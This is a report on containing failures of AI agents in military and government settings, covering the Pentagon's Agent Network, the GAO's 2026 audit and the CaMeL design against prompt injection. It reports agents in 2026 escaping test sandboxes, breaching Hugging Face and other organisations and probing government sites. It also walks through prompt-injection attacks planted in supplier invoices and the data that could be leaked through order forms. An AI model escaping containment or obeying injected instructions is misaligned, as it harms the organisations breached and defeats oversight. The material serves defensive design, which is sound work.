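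An agent that orders spare parts for an air base might read stock levels and suppliers' emails, then place orders. If it misreads a number, it might order 400 fuel pumps instead of 40. An outsider can also mislead it on purpose through *prompt injection*, for example by adding a line to a supplier's invoice that looks like an instruction from the base. The agent may obey that line because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that developers may never eliminate prompt injection completely, because the models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data.

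*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a similar procurement agent. Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, wrote the guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the American signals intelligence agency, which announced it on 30 April (NSA, 2026). An organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The attacker acts through the agent's own account, so the logs look normal and detection takes longer. Security engineers call such an agent a *confused deputy*, a trusted program that someone exploits to do what they don't have permission to do.

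### The Pentagon's Agent Network

The Pentagon announced Agent Network, its main project for military agents, on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. The official release is titled *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. DOW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department's AI office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. Palantir, which makes Maven, and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply technology. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds".

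According to the release, Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself, and commanders make every decision. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) described the project more broadly, as covering battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The two descriptions are compatible if the agents only read and advise. However, the release includes a promise of testing and oversight but no list of what the agents may change. An agent that can redirect a drone's camera or edit a list of possible targets affects an operation even if a commander approves every strike. Defense One (2026) noted in its launch report that concerns about the power and governance of such agents persist.

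Commercial models were also spreading to classified networks. In February, OpenAI announced an agreement to run its models in the Pentagon's classified environments, and in May the Pentagon announced agreements with several companies, including Google and Microsoft. Agents could reach many users through existing software such as Maven. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every combatant command already used it.

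Agent Network is hard to reconcile with advice that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, co-signed eight weeks before the launch. The advice, from ASD's ACSC and its partners, is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Targeting is both risky and sensitive. The advice does not bind the Pentagon, which could argue that its classified networks are better protected than an ordinary company's and that people still make the decisions. The first argument depends on how well the networks contain an agent that goes wrong.

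### What developers' agents reached in 2026

Several AI developers found in 2026 that their own agents had left the environments meant to contain them. In an attack from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to isolate them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

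Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a software package published by one of the models had run on 15 outside systems. Developers' agents also reached a portal for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, and the Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites. Even if an agent changes nothing on a site it reaches, the barrier in front of that site has failed.

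*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion piece by a security company's executive, gives delays of 72 days, 84 days and about four months before someone detected, reported or confirmed some of these problems. The figures combine different kinds of delay, but only the time before an agent stops determines how much damage it can do. A developer may find and stop an agent on the first day but not report it until the third month.

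In October the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published advice on such cases in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST is the national standards institute, CISA is the civilian cyber security agency, and "super intelligence" is the government's term for the most advanced AI. The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but may also suit organisations that use them. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise building controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

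Their definition of a control incident covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. It excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker instructed the agent to take them. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, but a design meant to contain failures has to work in both cases, since the base loses the same money whether its agent misreads an invoice or follows instructions an attacker hid in one.

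### Fewer permissions, fewer connections

Under least privilege, the parts agent could read stock levels and submit orders from an approved catalogue, but it could not change contracts, approve payments or see personnel files. ASD's ACSC and its partners add several rules for agents. Each agent should have its own identity and keys, so that the logs show which one acted. Its permissions should expire when the job ends, and the system should check them at every request, not just at start-up. Otherwise an agent given extra access for an exercise in March might still have it in November. Agents also must not extend their own privileges.

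*Network segmentation* divides a network into segments with few connections between them, so that an intruder or a faulty agent in one cannot easily reach the others. The parts agent might run in a segment that connects only to the stock database and the ordering system. Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include a strict list of permitted network addresses behind a monitored gateway, and machines that the organisation uses once and then discards. ASD's ACSC and its partners want agents kept in enclaves where they cannot write to the logs, because an agent that can edit its own record can accidentally hide a mistake.

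Segmentation can still work when least privilege fails. An agent that obtains a password for the payment system can use it only if the agent's segment has a route to that system. But many organisations manage permissions and network routes from one administrative console. A single wrong setting there could open both, which would be a common-cause failure.

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, can help find gaps in a system's safeguards. It divides the system into its environment, software platform, AI model and training data, and requires a safeguard against each risk in at least one of these. If developers cannot remove the model's vulnerability to prompt injection, the base has to guard against it in the platform or the environment. The paper also warns that security assessors used to conventional software may miss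 threats specific to AI, because AI systems do not always behave the same way twice.

The *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* from the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) applies to every AI system that the department uses or operates. It is guidance, and each organisation decides which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible. Organisations must document departures from their normal security controls so that the official who authorises the system can judge the risk. This is better than allowing undocumented exceptions, but the official may be under pressure to approve.

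The guide also leaves out *zero trust*, the practice of verifying every request even when it comes from inside the network. DoD reasons that zero trust protects data whether or not AI is involved. That is true, but an agent using a valid account could open 50 files in a minute, whereas a person might open 50 in a day. ASD's ACSC and its partners do recommend applying zero-trust principles to agents.

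### Moving data between classification levels

Military networks are already segmented by secrecy. Kressel and colleagues cite the Bell-LaPadula model, the classic rule for such networks, under which sensitive information should not flow from a more secret environment to a less secret one. A *data diode* enforces this rule in hardware. A transmitter on the less secret side sends light down a fibre to a receiver on the secret side, and the link has no equipment for sending anything back. An agent on the secret side can then read public shipping notices but cannot leak information through that link.

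A data diode protects secrecy but does not stop false or malicious text from entering the secret network. A supplier's invoice with a hidden instruction would pass through like any other invoice. If the agent followed the instruction, it might delete stock records, even though it could not send them to the attacker.

The parts agent also has to send orders down to suppliers, which requires a *guard*, a device that inspects each message and passes only what the rules allow. A guard works much better on a form than on free text. Suppose that the order form lets the agent choose one of 100,000 parts, a quantity from 1 to 50 and one of 20 depots. The most information it can hide in one order is

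log₂(100,000 × 50 × 20) ≈ 26.6 bits.

At 40 orders an hour, the form can carry 1,063 bits, or about 133 bytes, an hour. A single free-text note of 2,000 characters could carry 15 times as much. A short password could still leak through the form eventually, so the guard reduces the risk without removing it. However, the limit makes large thefts impractical. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) recommends hardening the interfaces through which someone could steal a model. A one-terabyte model would take more than 800,000 years to pass through this form.

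The model can also retain secrets. Kressel and colleagues point out that if processing sensitive data does not change a model, that processing cannot cause the model to leak the data later. If the model does change, for example through further training, the agency has to treat the whole model as sensitive, because someone might extract the data with a well-chosen question. The same should apply to an agent's memory, the notes it saves between tasks. An agency could not safely move an agent from a secret project to an unclassified one without erasing those notes.

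### Checking each tool call

An agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to other software, such as "order part 4471, quantity 40". A separate program can check each call before carrying it out, much as a runtime monitor checks an AI pilot's commands. For the parts agent, the checker could require that the part is in the catalogue, that the base has aircraft that use it, and that the quantity is no more than the base used last year. These rules would stop an order for 400 fuel pumps at a base that used 60 last year, but not an unnecessary order for 40.

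ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a list of approved tools and versions, and human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse. They insist that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval, because an agent that misjudges a task may also misjudge its importance. They also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy. The two agents may share a weakness if they run on the same language model, so the second should supplement fixed rules rather than replace them.

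Their advice on prompt injection includes using filters for malicious instructions and clearly ranking, by priority, the instructions in the text the model receives. Both can reduce the number of successful attacks. But a filter can miss an attack worded in a new way, and a ranking written into the model's instructions works only if the model follows it.

### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from the plan

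*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes a stricter design called CaMeL. It divides an agent's work between two language models and conventional software.

The first model receives the user's request but none of the outside data, and writes a plan as a short computer program. The second model reads untrusted text, such as emails, and extracts the values that the plan asks for, but it has no tools. The conventional software, called an interpreter, runs the plan. It tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against security rules that people have written.

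Suppose a clerk tells the parts agent to order whatever replacement for a worn valve a certain supplier offers in today's email. The first model plans four steps: find the email, extract the part number, place the order and confirm it to the clerk. The email contains a hidden instruction to send the base's stock list to an outside address. The first model never receives this instruction, so its plan contains no step for sending the list. The model that processes the email can't send anything.

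The attacker can still try to change a value within the plan, for example by replacing the valve's part number with that of an expensive engine. The tags protect against this by showing the interpreter that the part number came from an outsider's email. A rule could then require any such number to match a list of approved valves or the clerk to confirm it. This tracking of values is CaMeL's main addition to an earlier two-model proposal by the programmer Simon Willison.

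The team tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel booking. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. Losing about seven tasks seems a small sacrifice for a protection that does not depend on recognising the attack. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and vendors charge for) in the median case.

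The guarantee is narrower than it may appear. If an email contains a false statement, the second model will still extract it faithfully. An attacker who controls part of a report can influence a summary of it. The first model can also write a bad plan in response to an honest request. Someone has to write the security rules, and if these require confirmation too often, users will approve actions without reading them. Information may also leak indirectly, for example through the number of times the plan repeats a step. CaMeL would not have caught the false entry at Minab either, because it came from the military's own database and would have carried a trusted tag.

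*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner built at Microsoft that tracks where data came from and how secret it is. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways to build agents that resist injection. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

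Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to protect, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the previous one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) had the model write a full plan with branches before it saw the screen. Their design kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. A military analyst's agent that follows unexpected leads through intelligence files would probably face the same difficulty, because it can't plan every step before it starts reading.

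### Changes that people can undo

If a bad tool call passes every check, the damage depends on whether someone can undo the change. The agent could make its changes in a copy of the stock database, and a person or a set of tests could approve them before they are applied to the live one. The system could also save earlier versions so that an engineer can restore yesterday's records. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend this kind of rollback and want designers to classify an agent's actions by how reversible they are.

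Restoring an old version of the data becomes harder as time passes. If an agent corrupts a stock count at nine o'clock and three other programs have used it by noon, engineers have to find and correct those programs' outputs too. Restoring the version from before the error would also erase the records of deliveries correctly entered since. Some actions, such as sending a secret to the wrong person, cannot be undone.

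Designers can delay some irreversible actions to leave time to cancel them. If a base's ordering system holds each order for four hours before sending it to the supplier, the base can cancel it for free during that time.

### How much a faulty agent can spend

The parts agent also shows how to calculate a limit on losses in advance. Let *r* be the number of orders per hour, *c* the highest permitted cost of an order and *T* the number of hours until someone detects the fault and stops the agent. If every order is wrong and the base can't return anything, the loss is at most

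*r* × *c* × *T* = 40 × $5,000 × 3 = $600,000.

If the agent must stop after five orders and wait for a person's approval, it can lose at most 5 × $5,000 = $25,000 before someone looks. The table compares these two cases with an hourly budget and with holding periods. The last column uses 72 days, one of the delays that Parnes gives, as a pessimistic value for *T*.

| Limit on the agent | Greatest loss if detection takes 3 hours | Greatest loss if detection takes 72 days |
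|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | $346 million |
| Budget of $100,000 an hour | $300,000 | $173 million |
| Orders held for 2 hours | $200,000 | $345 million |
| Orders held for 4 hours | $0 | $345 million |
| Approval after every 5 orders | $25,000 | $25,000 |

Holding orders works perfectly if the hold is longer than the time to detection, but is almost useless if detection takes weeks. The approval rule needs no separate alarm, because the approval is itself a check, but it relies on the approver noticing bad batches. If the approver misses half of them, the agent gets through two batches on average and the expected loss doubles to $50,000. If automation bias makes the approver miss nine in ten, the expected loss approaches $250,000.

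All the agents must also share a single budget of orders. Ten agents with an allowance of five orders each can lose $250,000, and an agent that can create further agents could in principle multiply its allowance indefinitely. The $5,000 must be an enforced maximum per order, not an average, because an order for a jet engine could cost far more than the average.

A rate limit helps most when a fault makes an agent work faster than usual. It would not catch the parts agent ordering the wrong items at its usual 40 an hour, and the hourly budget in the table would halve the agent's normal work. Running the agent also costs money. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes October guidance from CISA and four allied agencies on attacks that use up an organisation's tokens or budget. One such attack makes a model process its own output in a loop. The agencies recommend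 reserving capacity for cyber defence and slowing routine tasks such as drafting emails when demand peaks. They also note that a sudden rise in token use can be a sign that someone is stealing data.

### Shutdown and the clerks who take over

After an agent's program is closed, orders may still be waiting in a queue, other agents may still be working on tasks it gave them, and its passwords still work. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to stop the affected agent automatically, pause similar ones and revoke any credentials the affected agent used, according to National Law Review. Before restarting the system, staff should rebuild it from versions they have verified and check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

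Pausing similar agents also means the base could lose all its agents at once. ExecutiveGov reports that CISA and its partners advise operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks ready in case AI becomes unavailable.

A base that uses an AI agent to order parts needs enough clerks to take over if the agent fails. If a clerk takes ten minutes to prepare an order, replacing an agent that places 40 an hour takes seven clerks. A base that has kept only two can handle 12 orders an hour, so it needs a list of which parts to order first, such as those for grounded aircraft. The clerks also need working accounts and recent practice, and the base could test both by switching the agent off for a day every few months.

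### The cost of tight limits

If checking a batch of five orders takes five minutes, the approval rule requires 40 minutes of staff time an hour for eight batches. Around the clock, that is 16 hours a day, or 5,840 hours a year. At an assumed $60 an hour, the base would pay about $350,000 a year to reduce the greatest loss from one fault by $575,000. On money alone, the rule would be worthwhile only if such a fault occurred more often than about once every 20 months.

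A mixed rule would be far less of a burden. Suppose the system holds routine orders for four hours and a clerk immediately reviews the five per cent marked urgent. At two urgent orders an hour and a minute per order, the reviews would take 48 minutes a day. A four-hour delay hardly matters for a part that takes a week to arrive. If a faulty agent marked everything urgent, the clerk would face 40 orders an hour and have good reason to stop the agent. The hold would still not help if nobody noticed a fault for days, so the base should also compare deliveries with real needs every day.

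Agent Network has less room for this kind of compromise because its goal, as the Department of War describes it, is to shorten the time from intelligence to informed options. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. But if an agent produces an option in ten seconds and an analyst needs ten minutes to check its sources, the check takes 98 per cent of the time, and a commander in a hurry will see it as the obvious step to cut.

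Limits on what an agent can change would slow Agent Network much less than limits on what it can propose. An agent that only reads and drafts can work at full speed while people or fixed rules control every change to a live system. But an agent that can search every intelligence file can expose more if someone misleads it, and a false option can reach a commander within seconds. The department could give each agent access only to the region and subject of its task, though agents would then miss some connections across regions and subjects. It could also show the age and source of the intelligence beside every option, which would add almost no delay.

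## What is written down about military AI systems, and what an audit found in 2026

To restrict an AI system or shut it down safely, staff need a written record of what it connects to, what its testers tried and who can take over its work. The 2021 commission called for better documentation in the same recommendation as designs that limit the consequences of failure. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published a review of how the Pentagon was applying its own AI principles, including a survey about ten military projects.

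### The records the commission asked for

Horvitz and colleagues recommend five kinds of record for any system that uses AI, including older systems to which an agency has added an AI component.

| Record | What it contains | How it helps to contain a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Their origin, how people labelled them, intended uses and warnings about reuse | Engineers can find every model that learned from a bad batch |
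| Model | The algorithm, its characteristics and its intended uses, alone or in a larger system | A unit can compare its own use with the intended one |
| Connections | Links and dependencies, and the complications they could cause | Staff can see who will receive a wrong output |
| Tests | Methods, error rates, thresholds and assumptions | A commander can compare the test conditions with today's |
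| Maintenance | When to retest, retrain or adjust the system | A change of setting leads to new tests before a failure |

Suppose an agency runs 60 image models and learns that one contractor labelled pipe lorries as rocket launchers in 5,000 training pictures. If the data records show that four models were trained on those pictures, the agency can suspend those four and keep using the rest. Without the records, it has to suspend all 60 or risk using the affected ones. Searching the records would also help after a data-poisoning attack.

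Staff can use a list of dependencies to trace forward from a faulty classifier to the people and programs that need a warning. They can also trace back from two safeguards, and may find that both consult the same terrain database and so could fail together. But the list goes out of date as soon as someone connects a new program without adding it.

Test results mean little without a record of the test conditions. Horvitz and colleagues point out that performance figures are statistics over many cases and vary with the settings and the workload. They want the record to state whether the data were real or simulated, and what testers assumed about the situations in which people would use the system.

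The maintenance record should require new tests when a unit uses the system in a different scenario or setting. It should also define "scenario" and "setting", because officers could otherwise disagree about, for example, whether a rocky coast counts as desert. Systems that keep learning during use need their own rules for retesting, because their behaviour can change without anyone installing a new version.

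### Labels for a narrow mission

A *mission label* would state the narrow task for which developers designed and tested a system. In a note to its chapter summary, NSCAI suggested only that teams of experts "explore the possibility" of such labels. Horvitz and colleagues warn of "off-label" use, meaning use outside that task. They borrow the term from medicine, where it means prescribing a drug for something its regulator has not approved.

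A label can show that a system is outside its intended conditions before it produces a wrong output. If the label reads "daylight, over desert", an operator knows there is a problem when the aircraft reaches the sea. A runtime monitor has to detect from the images that the classifier is performing poorly.

Software could enforce part of the label. The classifier could check the aircraft's position, the time of day and the type of camera, and run only within the limits, which would make it a self-protecting component. Other limits are harder to automate, since no sensor measures whether an enemy has changed its camouflage.

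Deciding how narrow the label should be is difficult. If it covers only the test range, every real mission falls outside it, and commanders will get used to overriding it. If it covers all terrain, it would never restrict anyone. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad in the same way.

A commander may still have good reasons to use a system outside its label, as doctors do when they prescribe drugs off-label. The commander could then record the reason and add a check, such as having a second analyst examine every output.

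### Logs for auditors and investigators

Horvitz and colleagues recommend logs of how developers built and tested the system, how it ran, and what its users did, because documents from before deployment can't show what happened on a particular day. An operating log would record each output with the input and internal states that led to it. A user log would show who had access to the system and what they did with it, with cryptographic controls to prevent anyone from denying their actions later. Auditors could use the logs to examine one action closely or follow performance over many months, and investigators could use them in a criminal case.

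Logs help contain a failure by making it quicker to trace. If an engineer learns on Friday that a classifier has been wrong since Tuesday, they can use the logs to find every map entry it has produced since then and everyone who opened one.

A drone doesn't have to transmit most of the data it records. Suppose its classifier labels 1,000 vehicles a day, and the drone stores a 500-byte log entry and a two-megabyte picture for each one. A radio link that carries one megabit per second can send the day's entries in four seconds, but the pictures would take almost four and a half hours. The drone could send the entries and keep the pictures until it lands, although a crash might then destroy the best evidence of its cause.

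In 2021, agencies and their overseers told the commission that they had trouble seeing what their AI systems were doing, while vendors wanted clearer requirements for what to log. Writing logging requirements into the purchase contract would help both, because adding logs to a finished product is usually harder than building them in.

### A desert classifier on the coast

Suppose developers test a drone video classifier on desert footage, and commanders later send the drones to a coastal theatre. A one-page record for the classifier might look like this, with invented figures.

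| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Mission label | Finds lorries and rocket launchers on land, in daylight, over desert, from 3,000 to 6,000 metres. For advice to analysts only |
| Training data | 120,000 pictures from two desert ranges. One contractor labelled them. No boats, surf or wet ground |
| Model | Version 3.2. Does not learn in use |
| Inputs | Type A daylight camera, terrain map |
| Outputs go to | Analysts' map, target-ranking program |
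| Tests | Real desert video. Found 94% of launchers and mislabelled 0.5% of other vehicles as launchers. No tests in sea haze or with salt on the lens |
| Retest before use if | The terrain, climate, camera, model version or a receiving program changes |
| Fallback | Analysts watch the video without labels, two feeds each |
| Responsible officer | Name and date of last review |

The mission label shows that the coast is out of bounds, but the "retest before use" entry requires new tests because the terrain and climate have changed. The fallback entry describes what the unit should do in the meantime and how much it will lose, since ten video feeds would need five analysts. The unit also has to disconnect the classifier from the target-ranking program, because the labels will still affect the target list if it only tells analysts to ignore them.

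A retest matters because the system could get much worse without its overall accuracy falling much. Suppose the cameras see 1,000 ordinary vehicles and two launchers a day. In the desert, the classifier labels about five ordinary vehicles as launchers and finds an average of 1.9 of the two launchers, so 27 per cent of its launcher labels are right. On the coast, it might mistake boats on trailers for launchers. If it mislabels five per cent of ordinary vehicles and finds 80 per cent of launchers, it produces 50 false labels and 1.6 true ones a day, so only three per cent are right. Its accuracy over all vehicles would be about 95 per cent, down from 99.5.

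The retest need not take long. If testers check *n* ordinary vehicles and find no false launcher label, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To support the desert figure of 0.5 per cent, they need

*n* = 3 / 0.005 = 600 vehicles without an error.

At a minute each, 600 pictures would take ten hours to check. Real launchers are rare, so the testers would also have to park some of their own along a similar coast. If the classifier found the launcher in each of 29 separate trials, they could be 95 per cent confident that it detects more than 90 per cent of launchers (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The trials must differ from one another, because 600 pictures of the same ten lorries provide little more evidence than ten pictures.

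### What GAO asked ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. Officials had reported 378 AI use cases across the department by February 2026. They thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

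GAO selected ten Pentagon components, meaning services or agencies, and asked each about one project. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), Bot Mutiny's blog post on the review, lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and the defence agencies for intelligence, mapping and threat reduction. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Officials answered between June and August 2025, and GAO's descriptions of the projects are current to March 2026.

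| Subject | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six offices had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements | Four said theirs did not match the Responsible AI tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

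The six offices that had identified risks had at least looked for them. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the ten projects were at an early stage. A project with no working prototype may have little to assess, so the other four offices are harder to judge.

News accounts differ on how far the requirements of four projects departed from the tenets, the six areas of Responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in 2021. KJZZ reports that the requirements were not aligned with the tenets, while EconoTimes reports that none of the requirements matched. If EconoTimes is right, the four projects had no formal requirements based on the Pentagon's policy.

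The answers on monitoring are the most directly relevant to containment. An official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a project may be unaware of another office's plan to do so, but the project's engineers and its monitors need to be able to find each other quickly when a system goes wrong.

Some officials described practical obstacles. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that vendors disclosed too little about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models. A military service that buys such a model can't complete the data and model records itself, but it can still record its own tests, connections and fallback, which are more useful during a failure.

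### Three people for 378 projects

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads its work on AI and has a Responsible AI Division. In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for this work, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring. The head of the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department put the under secretary for research in charge of the office.

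The Pentagon leaves the work on individual projects to the components, so the division does not have to review all 378. But staff in the components told GAO that more access to experts would help them, and the division's three people can't provide much. If they split the projects evenly, each person would have 126, which in a year of 230 working days leaves less than two days per project.

The working council through which the components share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that during the gap, four components had problems that cooperation could have eased. Of the 64 lines of effort in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026.

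In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence noted that the Pentagon was the only agency with a dedicated lead for responsible AI. It warned that agencies without full-time staff for this work would not succeed in adopting the practices it recommended.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter with defined responsibilities and a meeting schedule, and that it address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon had not acted on either by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

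GAO's older recommendations are a better guide to what may happen. In 2022 GAO advised the Pentagon to define its organisations' responsibilities when they work together on AI, and the Pentagon agreed. GAO later asked for a timeline for identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed, planned to define the relevant job roles by September 2026 and said it needed more money. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, both recommendations remain open, and GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry them out.

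### What ten answers can and cannot show

GAO cautions that its ten cases cannot show how common the problems are across the department. If three of ten randomly chosen officials did not know about monitoring, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the whole department would still run from about seven to 65 per cent, or from 25 to 247 of the 378 projects. GAO did not choose its cases at random, so even that range doesn't apply. One project also cannot represent a service as large as the Army.

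Ten answers can establish that a problem exists, and a single Marine Corps answer shows that some people on classified systems lacked the tools. The results also make it less likely that such gaps are very rare. If only five per cent of projects had an official who didn't know about monitoring, a random sample of ten would include three or more such projects about once in 87 attempts. But a sample that happened to favour immature projects could produce the same result.

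The survey also came before the department's January 2026 strategy, so it can't measure its effects. Most of the survey took place while the council was not meeting, and coordination may have improved since. Officials were describing their own projects, so a "yes" on monitoring does not show that the monitor works or that anyone would respond to its alarm.

### The American rules from 2021 to 2026

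The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. A memo from the deputy secretary in May 2021 reaffirmed them and added six tenets covering governance, troops' trust, product development, requirements, cooperation and the workforce. Czyz told NPR that the memo is not a department instruction, but that the department has signalled staff should implement it. An official can therefore leave the tenets out of a project's requirements without breaking a binding rule.

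The framework that the Biden administration issued with its national security memorandum in October 2024 was stricter and also covered intelligence agencies. For uses it classed as high-impact, agencies had to assess the system's purpose and risks and the quality of its data, test the system under realistic conditions, arrange an independent review and monitor the system in use. They also had to keep an inventory of these uses. These duties were similar to the commission's list, although agencies' chief AI officers could waive them.

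Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of deploying the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements that do not come from statute. According to GAO, the strategy "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

A vendor's usage policy can partly serve as a mission label, for instance by excluding a use for which the vendor has never tested its model. If the Pentagon removes the policy from the contract, it has to supply that information itself. The change doesn't prevent this, but the proprietary models the Air Force complained about would make it difficult.

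The latest text is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the June 2026 memorandum that also ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09.

| Text | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI memo, May 2021 | Still the source of the six tenets, but only guidance |
| Implementation plan, 2022 | Still in use, with 29 of 64 lines unfinished in April |
| National security AI framework, October 2024 | The administration revoked the memorandum on which it depended |
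| AI strategy, January 2026 | In force |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | In force |

Revoking the 2024 memorandum presumably also ended the framework's duties, except where an agency had copied them into its own rules. The 2021 memo remains in effect, but with less authority. According to EconoTimes, the January strategy requires the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with it, so the strategy should prevail where it conflicts with the memo. The Barrier Removal Board's authority extends to all requirements not set by statute, including the department's Responsible AI tenets.

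The commission's retest rule would apply to each new model, because a new model can behave differently in every program that uses it. If 40 programs use a model and testing each takes a team five working days, the department would need 200 team-days. To meet the 30-day goal, which allows about 21 working days, it would need ten teams. With a good list of dependencies, it could use fewer teams by first testing the programs that influence weapons or targets and leaving the old model in the others until they were tested.

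### The British directive

The UK Ministry of Defence published rules for AI in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The first part of a Joint Service Publication is usually mandatory, and the second usually gives guidance. The first part of JSP 936 sets out how defence organisations are to apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI. Teams have to assess and manage ethical risks throughout a system's life, and the main defence organisations appoint senior officers for responsible AI.

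The main difference from the American memo, which set out the 2021 tenets, is that a British project team breaks the ministry's rules if it ignores JSP 936. The directive also puts a named senior person in charge, which addresses a complaint that Representative Don Bacon made about the Pentagon in a May 2025 hearing. According to Military Times, he said the Pentagon often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

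But a mandatory directive doesn't prove that teams comply. To compare the two countries properly, an auditor would have to ask ten British project teams GAO's questions.

### Speed against assurance

In a January speech at SpaceX, quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth called it "unacceptable" that the department worked on staffing and committee cycles lasting months or years. He argued that moving too slowly would put national security at greater risk than AI with "imperfect alignment". There is some evidence that paperwork causes delay. In a survey of defence IT leaders, 43 per cent named governance and compliance among the main reasons that AI projects stall, according to MeriTalk's *The Pentagon’s Push From Lab to Operational AI*.

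But in the same survey, 44 per cent blamed insufficient planning for cyber security, and 37 per cent had difficulty validating models in classified environments. Too little assurance work held those leaders up. Only 27 per cent of organisations had an approved framework for governing AI. Some of the delay may therefore come from having no agreed process, because a team that doesn't know what evidence its approving official will accept can spend months producing the wrong kind.

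Whether documentation is worthwhile depends heavily on how long it takes. If a system that detects incoming drones would save two soldiers' lives a month, delaying it three months for a review would lead to six deaths. If the review's only benefit is to prevent an accident that would kill 12 people, it must lower the chance of that accident by at least 50 percentage points to make up for the delay. A one-page record that takes two days would lead to about 0.13 deaths on average, so it would need to lower the chance by only about one percentage point.

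Supporters of evaluation reply that it speeds adoption. NSCAI argued that leaders will not adopt AI systems that often fail or behave unpredictably, and operators will not use them. Owen Daniels of CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Patriot's record supports their argument, since its mistakes led to the restrictions that sidelined it in Iraq.

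The argument is weaker for chatbots. In MeriTalk's survey, 97 per cent of respondents said generative AI had measurably raised productivity, although most of their organisations had no approved governance framework. The analyst who sent out the false report about the Chinese ship was evidently willing to use a chatbot without an evaluation. People often adopt convenient tools too readily, and in those cases the reason to document a tool is to limit the harm when it is wrong, whatever the effect on adoption.

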